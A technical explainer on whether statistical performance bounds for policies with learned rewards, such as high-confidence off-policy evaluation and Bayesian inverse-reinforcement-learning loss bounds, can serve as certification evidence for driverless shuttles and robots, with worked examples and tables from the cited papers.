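# Statistical performance bounds on learned-reward policies as evidence for certifying robots and vehicles

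## What is being certified, and what would a statistical bound claim?

A robot or driverless vehicle uses a rule called a policy to choose its next action from its sensor readings. Today the policy is usually a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning, one common way to train it, scores each step the machine takes and repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the total score over a whole trip or task. The score for each step is called the reward, and the total is called the return. An engineer can write the reward by hand, or a program can infer it from recordings of people doing the task or from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. An inferred reward is called a learned reward.

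Before a robot or vehicle works beside people or carries passengers, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. Two families of statistical methods might help, because each gives a bound on a policy's performance that holds with a stated probability. High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) calculates the bound from logs of a different policy, while posterior methods calculate it from a probability distribution over the rewards that people may have had in mind. Whether either bound can serve as evidence of safety depends on what it measures.

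### Written and learned rewards

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, define the return of a trip of T steps as the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

They then rescale it, R = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min), so that every trip scores between 0 and 1. Traffic and weather vary, so the same policy earns different returns on different trips. The quantity of interest is the expected return, the average of R over all the trips the policy might produce.

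A good reward for driving is hard to write because it has to balance progress, comfort and clearance from other road users. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) warns that an optimiser may exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain them. In the textbook's example, a robot must learn to cross a city quickly using only an expert's routes. If it copies the expert's turns, it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it infers that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

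In the simplest version, the program represents each moment as a list of features, such as speed or the gap to the vehicle ahead, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It picks initial weights, finds the policy that earns the most reward under them, compares that policy's driving with the expert's, and adjusts the weights, repeating the process until the two roughly match.

Demonstrations alone never determine the weights, though. If every weight is zero, all policies are equally good, including the expert's, so zero weights fit any demonstrations. The problem remains when the weights are not zero. Suppose that human drivers always slow down outside a school. They may be watching for children, obeying a speed limit or sparing their passengers a speed bump. If the three always occur together in the recordings, three different rewards fit equally well, and they lead to different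 driving only where the three occur separately, such as when a child runs out somewhere else. Gammelli and colleagues call this reward ambiguity. Algorithms resolve it with an extra rule, for instance by choosing the explanation that assumes the least while still matching the data, but the rule adds no information about what the drivers cared about.

Preferences give a learned reward by another route. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for autonomous vehicles, uses the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators compare two drives, A and B, and pick the better one. The model takes the probability that they pick A to be

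P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two drives. Equal totals give a coin toss, and a lead of two points gives A an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Only the difference between the totals enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The zero of such a scale is arbitrary, and no point on it marks where acceptable driving begins.

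Planners of this general kind already run on public roads. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the self-driving company Motional tested in Las Vegas. A search procedure proposes candidate trajectories, and a network that learned its scoring from 1,360 hours of expert human driving picks the most human-like one. The search has its own hand-written reward with a heavy penalty for collisions, so safety does not depend on the learned scorer alone. Over 268 miles, the safety driver took over for safety reasons about once every 18 miles. An earlier planner with the same kind of learned scorer but a cruder way of proposing trajectories needed a takeover every 1.4 miles.

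The two had looked similar in simulation, with about 0.01 at-fault collisions per scenario over some 7,000 scenarios. Tomov and colleagues caution that reducing a planner's performance to one score can hide critical limitations. This applies directly to HCOPE and posterior bounds, since both bound a single score. The takeover counts are also an imperfect measure of safety, because replays showed that many of the takeovers prevented no collision.

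### The shuttle and the three claims

An imaginary operator runs a low-speed driverless shuttle on a fixed route. Each trip lasts 15 minutes, during which the planner makes 100 decisions, one every nine seconds, such as whether to pull away, hold back for a pedestrian or pass a parked van. Other software handles steering and braking corrections, which happen much faster. The operator has logs of 200,000 trips under its old planner, or 50,000 hours of driving and 20 million decisions. Its engineers have now trained a new planner on a reward learned from human driving, but the new planner has never carried a passenger. Researchers call the old planner the behaviour policy because it produced the data, and the new one the evaluation policy because its performance is in question.

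The operator wants to know whether the new planner is good enough, and "good enough" could mean any of these:

- (a) The new planner's expected return is high under a known reward.
- (b) Its expected return is high under the rewards that the demonstrations make plausible.
- (c) The rate at which the shuttle harms people on the road is below a stated limit.

HCOPE addresses claim (a). The reward must be known, but only in the sense that a computer can calculate it for every logged trip. A learned reward meets this condition once training has fixed it, even if it misrepresents what people want from a shuttle. The method gives each logged trip an importance weight, which is how much more or less likely the trip's actions would have been under the new planner, and derives a lower bound from the weighted returns. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on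 choosing web advertisements, where a bad policy reduces clicks.

Posterior bounds address claim (b). Because many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weight each reward by how well it explains the demonstrator's behavior. For each reward, they calculate how much less return the policy gets than the best policy for that reward. They then bound a bad but not worst case, such as the loss that the policy stays under for 95% of the weighted rewards.

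The units of that loss are arbitrary. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the loss ten times larger, so Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. In their driving simulator, the loss bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars and 1.09 for one that ignored them and averaged 13.65 collisions. The bounds rank the two policies correctly, which is what Brown and Niekum set out to show, but a reader could not calculate the number of collisions from them.

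Regulators ask for claim (c), which can fail even when claim (a) holds. Suppose the old planner scores 0.90 on every trip and injures nobody. The new one drives more smoothly and scores 0.91 on ordinary trips, but on one trip in a thousand it injures someone and scores 0. Its expected return is 0.999 × 0.91, or about 0.909, so it ranks higher by this measure, yet it would injure people on about 200 of another 200,000 trips. A heavier penalty for injuries could reverse the ranking, but someone would have to choose that penalty, and recordings of careful drivers contain almost no injuries from which a program could infer it.

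### Confidence and credible bounds

Both kinds of bound come with a percentage, and the percentages mean different things.

The percentage in a confidence bound describes the procedure that produces the bound. The operator picks an error rate δ, say 0.05, and computes a lower bound L from its logs. In the notation of *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), a paper on the same problem, the requirement is that L ≤ V(π_e) with probability at least 1 − δ, where V(π_e) is the expected return of the evaluation policy. L is the random quantity here, because it depends on which trips were logged. If the operator could repeatedly collect 200,000 fresh trips and recompute L, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or below the true value, whatever that value is. The guarantee holds only if the procedure's assumptions about the data are true.

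A credible bound describes a state of belief. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards chosen before anyone looks at the demonstrations, and a model of how a person with a given reward would behave. Bayes' rule uses the demonstrations and this model to update the prior into a posterior. A 95% credible bound holds for rewards that make up 95% of the posterior. Two teams with the same demonstrations but different priors can get different bounds without either having made a mistake.

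Brown and Niekum call their bound "high-confidence", and part of it is an ordinary confidence bound. They can draw only finitely many rewards from the posterior, so they add a margin for sampling error. More computing time shrinks that margin but doesn't correct errors in the prior or the model of the demonstrator, so an assessor who doubts either has no reason to accept the 95% confidence level.

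### What the approving side asks for

Certification is a formal, documented statement that a product meets a set of requirements. Under type approval, the European system, a government authority examines a vehicle type and certifies it before sale. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies with federal safety standards. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the US road-safety agency NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a breach of those standards or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, which it usually identifies from a pattern of incidents. The shuttle's operator would therefore face an examiner before launch in Europe, while in the United States a federal regulator might look at its evidence only after problems had appeared.

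Most of the rules rely on the idea of unreasonable risk, and none of the definitions below includes return. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 26262, harm means injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also counts damage to property and the environment. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task) likewise requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

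To put a number on "unreasonable" risk, developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that the system must not exceed. For the shuttle, an illustrative criterion might be one injury per million trips. The criterion applies within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The shuttle's ODD could be this one route, in daylight, without snow.

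The argument that the shuttle meets its criterion within its ODD is part of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a UL 4600 safety case as a chain in which each safety claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning. A statistical bound could be one item of evidence in that chain, alongside crash tests, software audits and road trials.

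Claim (c) is a simplification. Koopman and Widen note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, none of which had definitively led to an injury. They also imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject. They conclude that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. A bound that cannot support one limit on the rate of harm will hardly support the whole set, so claim (c) is a fair minimum requirement.

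### From a score to a rate of harm

For a bound of type (a) or (b) to support claim (c), four things must be true.

1. The assumptions behind the bound hold for the shuttle as it will actually run, on the same route, with the same vehicle, and in situations that the logs or demonstrations represent. The National Academies' committee found that some assumptions on which machine-learning components depend, about how novel or out-of-domain situations will differ from familiar ones, cannot be checked before deployment.
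2. The reward treats harm as people would. For a bound of type (a), this has to be true of the one reward in use. For a bound of type (b), rewards that weigh injuries properly must be among the candidates, and the prior must not have made them negligible.
3. Someone can justify a conversion from score to harm: a function h such that any policy with an expected return of at least L causes harm at a rate of at most h(L). A bound on policy loss needs a conversion of the same kind.
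4. The converted figure is no higher than the acceptance criterion. At one injury per million trips, h(L) has to come out at 0.000001 or less, and L is a bound on an average that a slightly smoother ride can shift by 0.01.

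## How does off-policy evaluation turn old logs into a performance guarantee?

HCOPE first reweights the old planner's logged returns so that their average estimates the new planner's expected return. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error to get the lower bound L. The reweighted estimate is correct on average, so the main difficulty is the size of the margin.

### Reweighting the logged trips

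The reweighting technique, importance sampling, works when the old planner chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose that behind a parked van the old planner passes 20% of the time and waits 80% of the time, while the new one would pass 29% of the time and wait 71%. Passing scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0.6. In 1,000 logged encounters the old planner passed about 200 times, too rarely to represent the new planner. The operator corrects for this by counting each pass 0.29/0.20 = 1.45 times and each wait 0.71/0.80 = 0.8875 times:

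(200 × 1.45 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.8875 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.687

If the new planner had driven, it would have averaged the same figure, 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.687. The old planner averaged 0.66.

A whole trip is a chain of such choices. Let s_t be the situation at decision t, a_t the action taken, and π_b(a|s) and π_e(a|s) the probabilities that the old and new planners choose action a in situation s. Under the old planner, a particular trip τ has the probability

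Pr(τ|π_b) = p(s₁) × π_b(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π_b(a₂|s₂) × …

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting situation, and P(s₂|s₁,a₁) is the probability that the road and its traffic then produce situation s₂. Nobody knows these two, but they are the same whichever planner is driving, so they cancel when the operator divides one trip probability by the other. Only the planners' own choices remain:

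w(τ) = Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b) = [π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)]

This is the importance weight of a trip with T decisions. Multiplying each trip's return R(τ) by its weight gives a weighted return X = w(τ)R(τ). Its average over the old planner's trips is the expected return of the new planner, because the old planner's probabilities cancel again:

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ|π_b) × [Pr(τ|π_e)/Pr(τ|π_b)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) × R(τ) = V(π_e)

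The operator therefore needs no simulator or traffic model, but does need to know how likely the old planner was to take each action it took. According to *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026), robot datasets rarely contain those probabilities, since they often mix human operators, scripts and earlier versions of a policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* points out that a new planner that never randomises also causes trouble, because a trip's weight falls to zero as soon as the old planner took a different action. Thomas and colleagues prove that if the new planner takes actions the old one never took, the weighted average can only come out too low, so a lower bound remains valid but becomes looser.

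### From an average to a lower bound

With n logged trips, the operator can calculate the sample average X̄ of the weighted returns. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, then gives

V(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where b is the largest value that a weighted return could possibly take. The trips must be independent of one another, but the inequality assumes nothing else about the shape of their distribution.

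If the shuttle had driven its 200,000 trips with the new planner, every weight would be 1, b would be 1, and the margin at δ = 0.05 would be about 0.003. But the logs come from the old planner. If a single decision can have a weight of 1.45, a trip of 100 decisions can have a weight of 1.45¹⁰⁰, which makes b about 10¹⁶ and the margin about 4 × 10¹³. Every return lies between 0 and 1, so a bound with that margin gives no information about the new planner.

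The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance S² of the weighted returns:

V(π_e) ≥ X̄ − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The range b is now divided by n instead of √n, which helps when extreme values are possible but rare. For the shuttle, the last term would still be about 6 × 10¹¹.

Thomas and colleagues solve this by capping the weighted returns, replacing each X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Capping cannot raise the average, so any lower bound on the average of Y is also a lower bound on the average of X. The Bernstein formula then applies with Y in place of X and c in place of b, and the largest possible weight no longer affects the bound. A high cap leaves the formula's last term large, while a low cap discards real return. The cap must be chosen without looking at the trips used to calculate the bound, so they choose it using one twentieth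 of the data and calculate the bound from the rest.

Their first test was a simplified version of mountain car, the simulated hill-climbing task, with 20 decisions per run and 100,000 logged runs. The largest weighted return that could have occurred was about 2.5 billion, while the largest that did occur was around 316. The average was 0.191, and the best cap was around 100. The 95% lower bounds differed greatly:

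| Inequality | 95% lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed value, not the largest possible) | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein (HCOPE) | 0.154 |

The second test used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user, and each click earned a reward of 1. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. With data from 2 million logged users, HCOPE gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just enough to show that the new policy was better. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could collect either sample in days or weeks. The shuttle's log is a tenth the size of the smaller sample, and each trip involves five times as many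 decisions.

### Why long trips defeat the method

At the parked van the average weight is 1, as it always is when the old planner sometimes takes every action the new one might. The average squared weight is 0.2 × 1.45² + 0.8 × 0.8875², or about 1.05. The excess over 1 measures how unevenly the weights are spread, and it compounds. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the rule for decisions whose weights are independent and follow the same distribution. If ρ is the weight of one decision, then

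E[w²] = (E[ρ²])ᵀ

For the shuttle, this factor is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. Dividing the number of trips by it gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of trips with the new planner that would estimate its average equally precisely. The operator's 200,000 trips have an effective sample size of about 1,500.

If every trip scores about 0.9, the variance of the weighted returns is about 106, and the square-root term of the Bernstein bound alone is 0.06. The old and new planners in the earlier example differed by about 0.01, and shrinking the term to that size would take nearly 8 million trips.

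With 500 decisions per trip, the factor is about 4 × 10¹⁰ and the whole log is worth far less than one trip. If a policy set the steering ten times a second, it would make 9,000 decisions in 15 minutes, and the factor would have about 190 digits. Researchers sometimes artificially reduce the number of decisions. In its version of mountain car, *Bootstrapping with Models* holds each action for four time steps to reduce the variance of the weights. Counting only one shuttle decision every nine seconds favors HCOPE in the same way.

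The effective sample size is a diagnostic rather than a bound, because it has no error rate. Analysts usually estimate it from the logged weights as (Σw)²/Σw², and the estimate will be too high if the log is missing the rare trips with huge weights. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses Cantelli's inequality to derive a valid bound from the average squared weight, but the guarantee requires the true average, not an estimate. With the shuttle's figures, the bound's 95% margin would be about 0.11. Continuous actions such as steering angles motivated the paper. When a policy draws these from a bell curve, the weights can have such heavy tails that ordinary Bernstein inequalities hardly apply.

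Importance weighting causes some of this loss, and some of it no method could avoid. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) studies the one-decision case and derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of any estimator. Part of that bound comes from actions missing from the log, and part from noise in the rewards. Importance weighting adds further error because actions with different average rewards also carry different weights. A simpler estimator, which averages the observed rewards for each action separately, removes that extra error as the log grows. Later methods add assumptions to try to remove the avoidable error in long tasks as well.

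### What later methods assume instead

**Doubly robust estimators** start from a learned model's prediction and use the weights only to correct it. For a single decision the estimate is

v̂(s) + ρ × (reward − q̂(s,a))

where q̂(s,a) is the reward that the model predicts for action a, and v̂(s) is the average of those predictions over the new planner's choices. If the model predicts 0.85 for a pass that scores 0.9, the weight multiplies an error of 0.05 instead of the full 0.9. A poor model does not bias the result as long as the old planner's action probabilities are known. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends this to sequences of decisions and notes that Hoeffding's inequality still applies. Its range term still depends on the largest weights, however, and the paper describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations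 instead.

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) presents two estimators that have less variance but some bias. The weighted doubly robust estimator divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. MAGIC blends that estimate with the model's prediction, in proportions chosen to minimise the mean squared error. In the paper's simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier estimators. Neither method gives a bound, and the bias can matter for safety. With few trips, the weighted estimator is biased towards the old planner's performance, so if the new planner is worse, a lower bound built on it can be too high.

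**Bootstrapping** replaces the inequality with repeated resampling. The analyst draws n trips from the log with replacement, recalculates the estimate, repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 5th percentile as a 95% lower bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* combines this procedure with learned models of how situations follow one another. Its bounds were much tighter than those from importance weighting, and in most tests they were too high no more than about 5% of the time, though more often when the log held only two runs. The paper calls such bounds "semi-safe" because resampling a finite log may not reproduce the true variation. When the method was deliberately given a type of model that could not represent the simulated physics, its estimate converged to the wrong value however much data was added. That error made the bound too low, but the paper warns that it could equally make a bound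 too high. It recommends the strict inequalities where safety must be guaranteed and there is enough data.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) weights individual moments instead of multiplying weights along a trip. Each weight is how much more often that pair of situation and action would occur under the new policy than it does in the log. A moment near the end of a trip then needs one ratio rather than a product of 100, and the method does not need the old policy's action probabilities. However, the logged moments must behave almost like independent draws, and the chosen family of functions must be able to represent the new policy's value. Dai and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee, but because it is conservative, they test a version whose confidence intervals are exact only as the log grows without limit. That version did well on two small simulated tasks, a frozen lake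 and a taxi. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the intervals contained the target less often than they should have. The target there was the median estimate from many neural networks trained on the same kind of logged data, not the policy's measured performance.

**Kernel Bellman bounds** rest on the condition that the long-run value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) collects all the value functions in a chosen class that violate this condition by no more than sampling noise allows. The lowest and highest policy values within that set become the bounds. They hold for finite samples without importance weights, and the constant that controls the noise allowance grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, which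 looks about 100 steps ahead, that square is 10,000, which is large but not exponential in the length of the task. The bounds are guaranteed only if the class contains the true value function, and it is hard to see how an assessor could confirm that for a neural-network planner in traffic.

**Conformal off-policy evaluation** predicts a range for the return of a single trip instead of bounding the average. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a new trip's return falls inside the range with probability at least 1 − α if the weights are exact. If the weights are learned, the guaranteed probability drops by half their average absolute error, which an operator can't measure without knowing the true weights. Regulators care more about individual trips than averages, but a 95% range can miss up to one trip in twenty and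 doesn't limit how bad those trips are, which makes it far too coarse for a limit of one injury per million trips.

The methods therefore differ in whether their stated confidence is guaranteed for a log of finite size:

| Method | Guaranteed at finite sample size? | What the guarantee or approximation rests on |
|---|---|---|
| HCOPE with capped weights | Yes | Independent trips, known action probabilities, a cap fixed beforehand |
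| Doubly robust with Hoeffding | Yes, but usually very loose | Independent trips, known action probabilities, bounded weights |
| Doubly robust with a normal approximation | No | Enough trips for the average to follow a bell curve |
| Weighted doubly robust, MAGIC | No, estimates only | Known action probabilities; large samples |
| Bootstrapping | No | A log that represents the true variation; an accurate model, if the estimate comes from one |
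| CoinDICE | In theory; the tested version is approximate | Nearly independent moments, a rich enough function class, successful optimisation |
| Kernel Bellman | Yes | The true value function lies in the chosen class |
| Conformal | Yes, for one trip's return | Exact weights; less coverage with learned ones |

### Recent bounds and tests on robots

Several recent advances concern contextual bandits, problems with a single decision where nothing compounds. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, series of intervals [L_t, U_t] that satisfy

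P(the true value lies in [L_t, U_t] for every t) ≥ 1 − α

An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a single analysis of the data. If an operator recalculates it every week and stops at the first good result, each recalculation adds another chance of being wrong. A confidence sequence keeps its 95% guarantee across all of those recalculations together. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) strengthens the conformal guarantee by letting the analyst set the confidence level for reaching the promised coverage. It corrects for the difference between the logging policy and the one being evaluated by discarding some of the logged data, which widens its intervals.

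For sequences of decisions, *PERRY* (2025) combines real and synthetic trajectories to calculate confidence intervals, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses tasks small enough to list every situation in a table. A shuttle's camera images vary far too much to list this way.

Planning how the logs are collected can also help. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), written for recommender systems, reports that some logging policies need vastly more data than others to reach the same precision. The shuttle's operator could have the old planner randomise more, so that its logs would help evaluate more future candidates. An odd recommendation on a website does little harm, but on a road the planner would have to randomise only among actions that are all acceptably safe.

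Robotics researchers have mostly pursued accurate estimates rather than guaranteed bounds. Deng and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's eventual success from camera images, without importance weights. They tested it on a real arm that stacks blocks, using a log of 150 human demonstrations and 100 runs of another policy. Three policies that were not in the log succeeded in 33%, 58.5% and 81% of real trials. The network's estimates had an average relative error of 7.5%, compared with 10.3% for the best competing method, which generates video of what the robot would do. The runs lasted about 500 steps, and importance weights computed over whole runs of that length would usually be useless.

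The reported ±5 percentage points around the 7.5% is how much the error varied over three training runs, not a lower bound on any policy's success rate. The estimates also relied on a separate model to label which logged runs had succeeded, and its labels matched human labels 83.3% of the time. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a related labelling problem in which a recording stops before the robot has finished, so the run looks like a failure and the estimate comes out too low.

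Ranking policies is easier than certifying one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a test of 15 robot-grasping models with real success rates from 17% to 91%, in which an off-policy score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those rates. The survey concludes that off-policy evaluation helps to select policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs do not support. None of these robot tests produced a guaranteed lower bound, and none used logs from road driving.

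### Choosing a policy and certifying it

All the guarantees above assume that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data used to compute the bound. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all work on off-policy confidence intervals makes this assumption. In practice, engineers produce many candidate policies and keep the one that looks best, and a candidate can look best partly because the logged trips happen to make it seem better than it is.

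Suppose the operator computes a 95% lower bound for each of 20 candidate planners and submits the planner with the highest bound. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is too high could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the highest bound favours those that are too high, so the submitted bound can be wrong more than 5% of the time despite its "95% confidence" label.

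The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 gets δ = 0.0025. This raises the term ln(2/δ) in the Bernstein bound from 3.7 to 6.7, which widens the square-root part of the margin by only about 35%. Even with a million candidates, that part would only slightly more than double. But the correction requires a list of candidates drawn up in advance, and no such list exists when a training algorithm adjusts millions of network weights in response to the data.

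Some methods give guarantees that account for the selection of a policy. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, by Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), gives a lower bound designed for choosing among several policies, again for single decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds valid for both evaluation and selection. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, applies the error rate to the output of a whole training algorithm. The user sets a minimum performance and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. An operator who runs the algorithm every month with the same δ accumulates this risk.

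The most transparent solution is to split the data. The shuttle's operator could develop its planner on 150,000 trips and keep 50,000 for one final calculation. The operator would have to fix the reward, the planner, the cap and δ before anyone looked at the held-out trips. Splitting reduces precision, because 50,000 trips have an effective sample size of about 380 and the square-root term doubles to 0.12. If the planner fails and the engineers revise it in response, those 50,000 trips become development data too, and the next candidate needs fresh ones.

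## How can performance be bounded when the reward itself was learned?

Posterior methods, which judge a policy under many plausible rewards instead of one fixed reward, have less information to work with than HCOPE. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that HCOPE normally has the logged rewards and knows the policy that produced the logs. Human demonstrations provide neither, because nobody can observe the reward a driver had in mind or how likely that driver was to do something else. Posterior methods use a model of how people choose in place of this missing information.

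### Inferring a distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes that a demonstrator usually picks the better action but sometimes slips. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), measures how good an action is: it is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. If the demonstrator's reward is R, the model gives action a the probability

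P(a | s, R) = e^(c·Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(c·Q*(s,b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. This is the softmax formula, and with only two actions it has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter c, which some papers write as β, expresses trust in the demonstrator. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

Multiplying these probabilities over every step of the demonstrations D gives the likelihood P(D | R), and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

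P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The choice of c strongly affects how much a single demonstration shifts the probabilities. Suppose the shuttle's engineers consider two rewards equally plausible. Behind a parked van, the "cautious" reward makes waiting worth 0.3 more than passing, and the "brisk" reward makes it worth 0.3 less. A human driver waits once. With c = 1, the probability of the cautious reward rises from 50% to 57%. With c = 10 it rises to 95%, and with c = 50 the probability of the brisk reward falls to about 1 in 3 million. If the driver waited only because of a moment's inattention, a high c would make the engineers nearly certain of the cautious reward because of a mistake.

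A real reward has too many weights for a program to list every candidate, so it draws samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts with some set of weights, changes them slightly at random and compares the posterior probability of the new set with that of the old. If the new set is more probable, the program always moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new set's posterior probability divided by the old set's. Over a long run it visits each region of weights in proportion to the posterior, so the sets it visits serve as samples. Computing Q-values takes the most computation, because the program must solve the whole task again for every new set of weights.

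### From sampled rewards to a bound on loss

Brown and Niekum's 2017 algorithm turns the samples into a bound in four steps:

1. Draw N rewards R₁, …, R_N from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate the policy loss Zᵢ, the return of the best policy for Rᵢ minus the return of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½, rounded up.

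Here α is the quantile of interest and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The α-quantile of the losses is their Value-at-Risk (VaR), so the policy's loss is at most the 0.95-VaR for 95% of the posterior.

With 1,000 samples sorted in ascending order, the simplest estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 950th loss. But the number of samples that fall below the true 95th percentile varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. The formula therefore adds a margin: 950 + 1.645 × 6.9 − 0.5 is about 960.8, so the bound is the 961st loss. With 10,000 samples, the bound would be the 9,536th loss, which is proportionally closer to the 95% mark. The formula assumes that samples are independent, but neighbouring MCMC samples are correlated. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps for each grid world and kept every 20th, leaving about 500 samples.

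Losses in the remaining 5% of the posterior can be much larger, and VaR does not bound them. Brown and Niekum note that the same algorithm could use other risk measures, including conditional VaR, which averages the losses beyond the quantile.

### Grid worlds and simulated traffic

To check the bounds, Brown and Niekum needed tasks in which they knew the true reward. They generated 200 random 9×9 grids with eight kinds of terrain, gave each terrain a hidden weight and produced demonstrations from the best policy. They then compared their bound with one that Syed and Schapire had derived in 2008 from a Hoeffding-style inequality:

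| 95% confidence bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Grids in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older method would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95-VaR bound from a single demonstration. The older method's figures in the table are uninformative because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10, given that the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

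Syed and Schapire's bound holds whatever the demonstrator's weights are. The VaR bound is much tighter because it also relies on a prior and a model of the demonstrator, and both matched the grid experiments. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution as the prior, and the demonstrator was perfect, which a high setting of c = 100 matched. Under those conditions, a credible bound should be right about as often as stated. The 98% shows that the calculation works, but it is no evidence that human drivers choose by the softmax formula.

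Brown and Niekum also tested a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were accurate and still tighter than a simple worst-case bound. Setting c too high makes the bound too optimistic. With c = 50, it often fell below the true loss because the program treated random moves as deliberate choices. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators. Brown and Niekum left the tuning of c for a particular demonstrator to future work.

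Their driving simulator tested ranking. From a single collision-free demonstration of 100 steps, the program had to rank three policies:

| Policy | Average collisions | 0.95-VaR bound on loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

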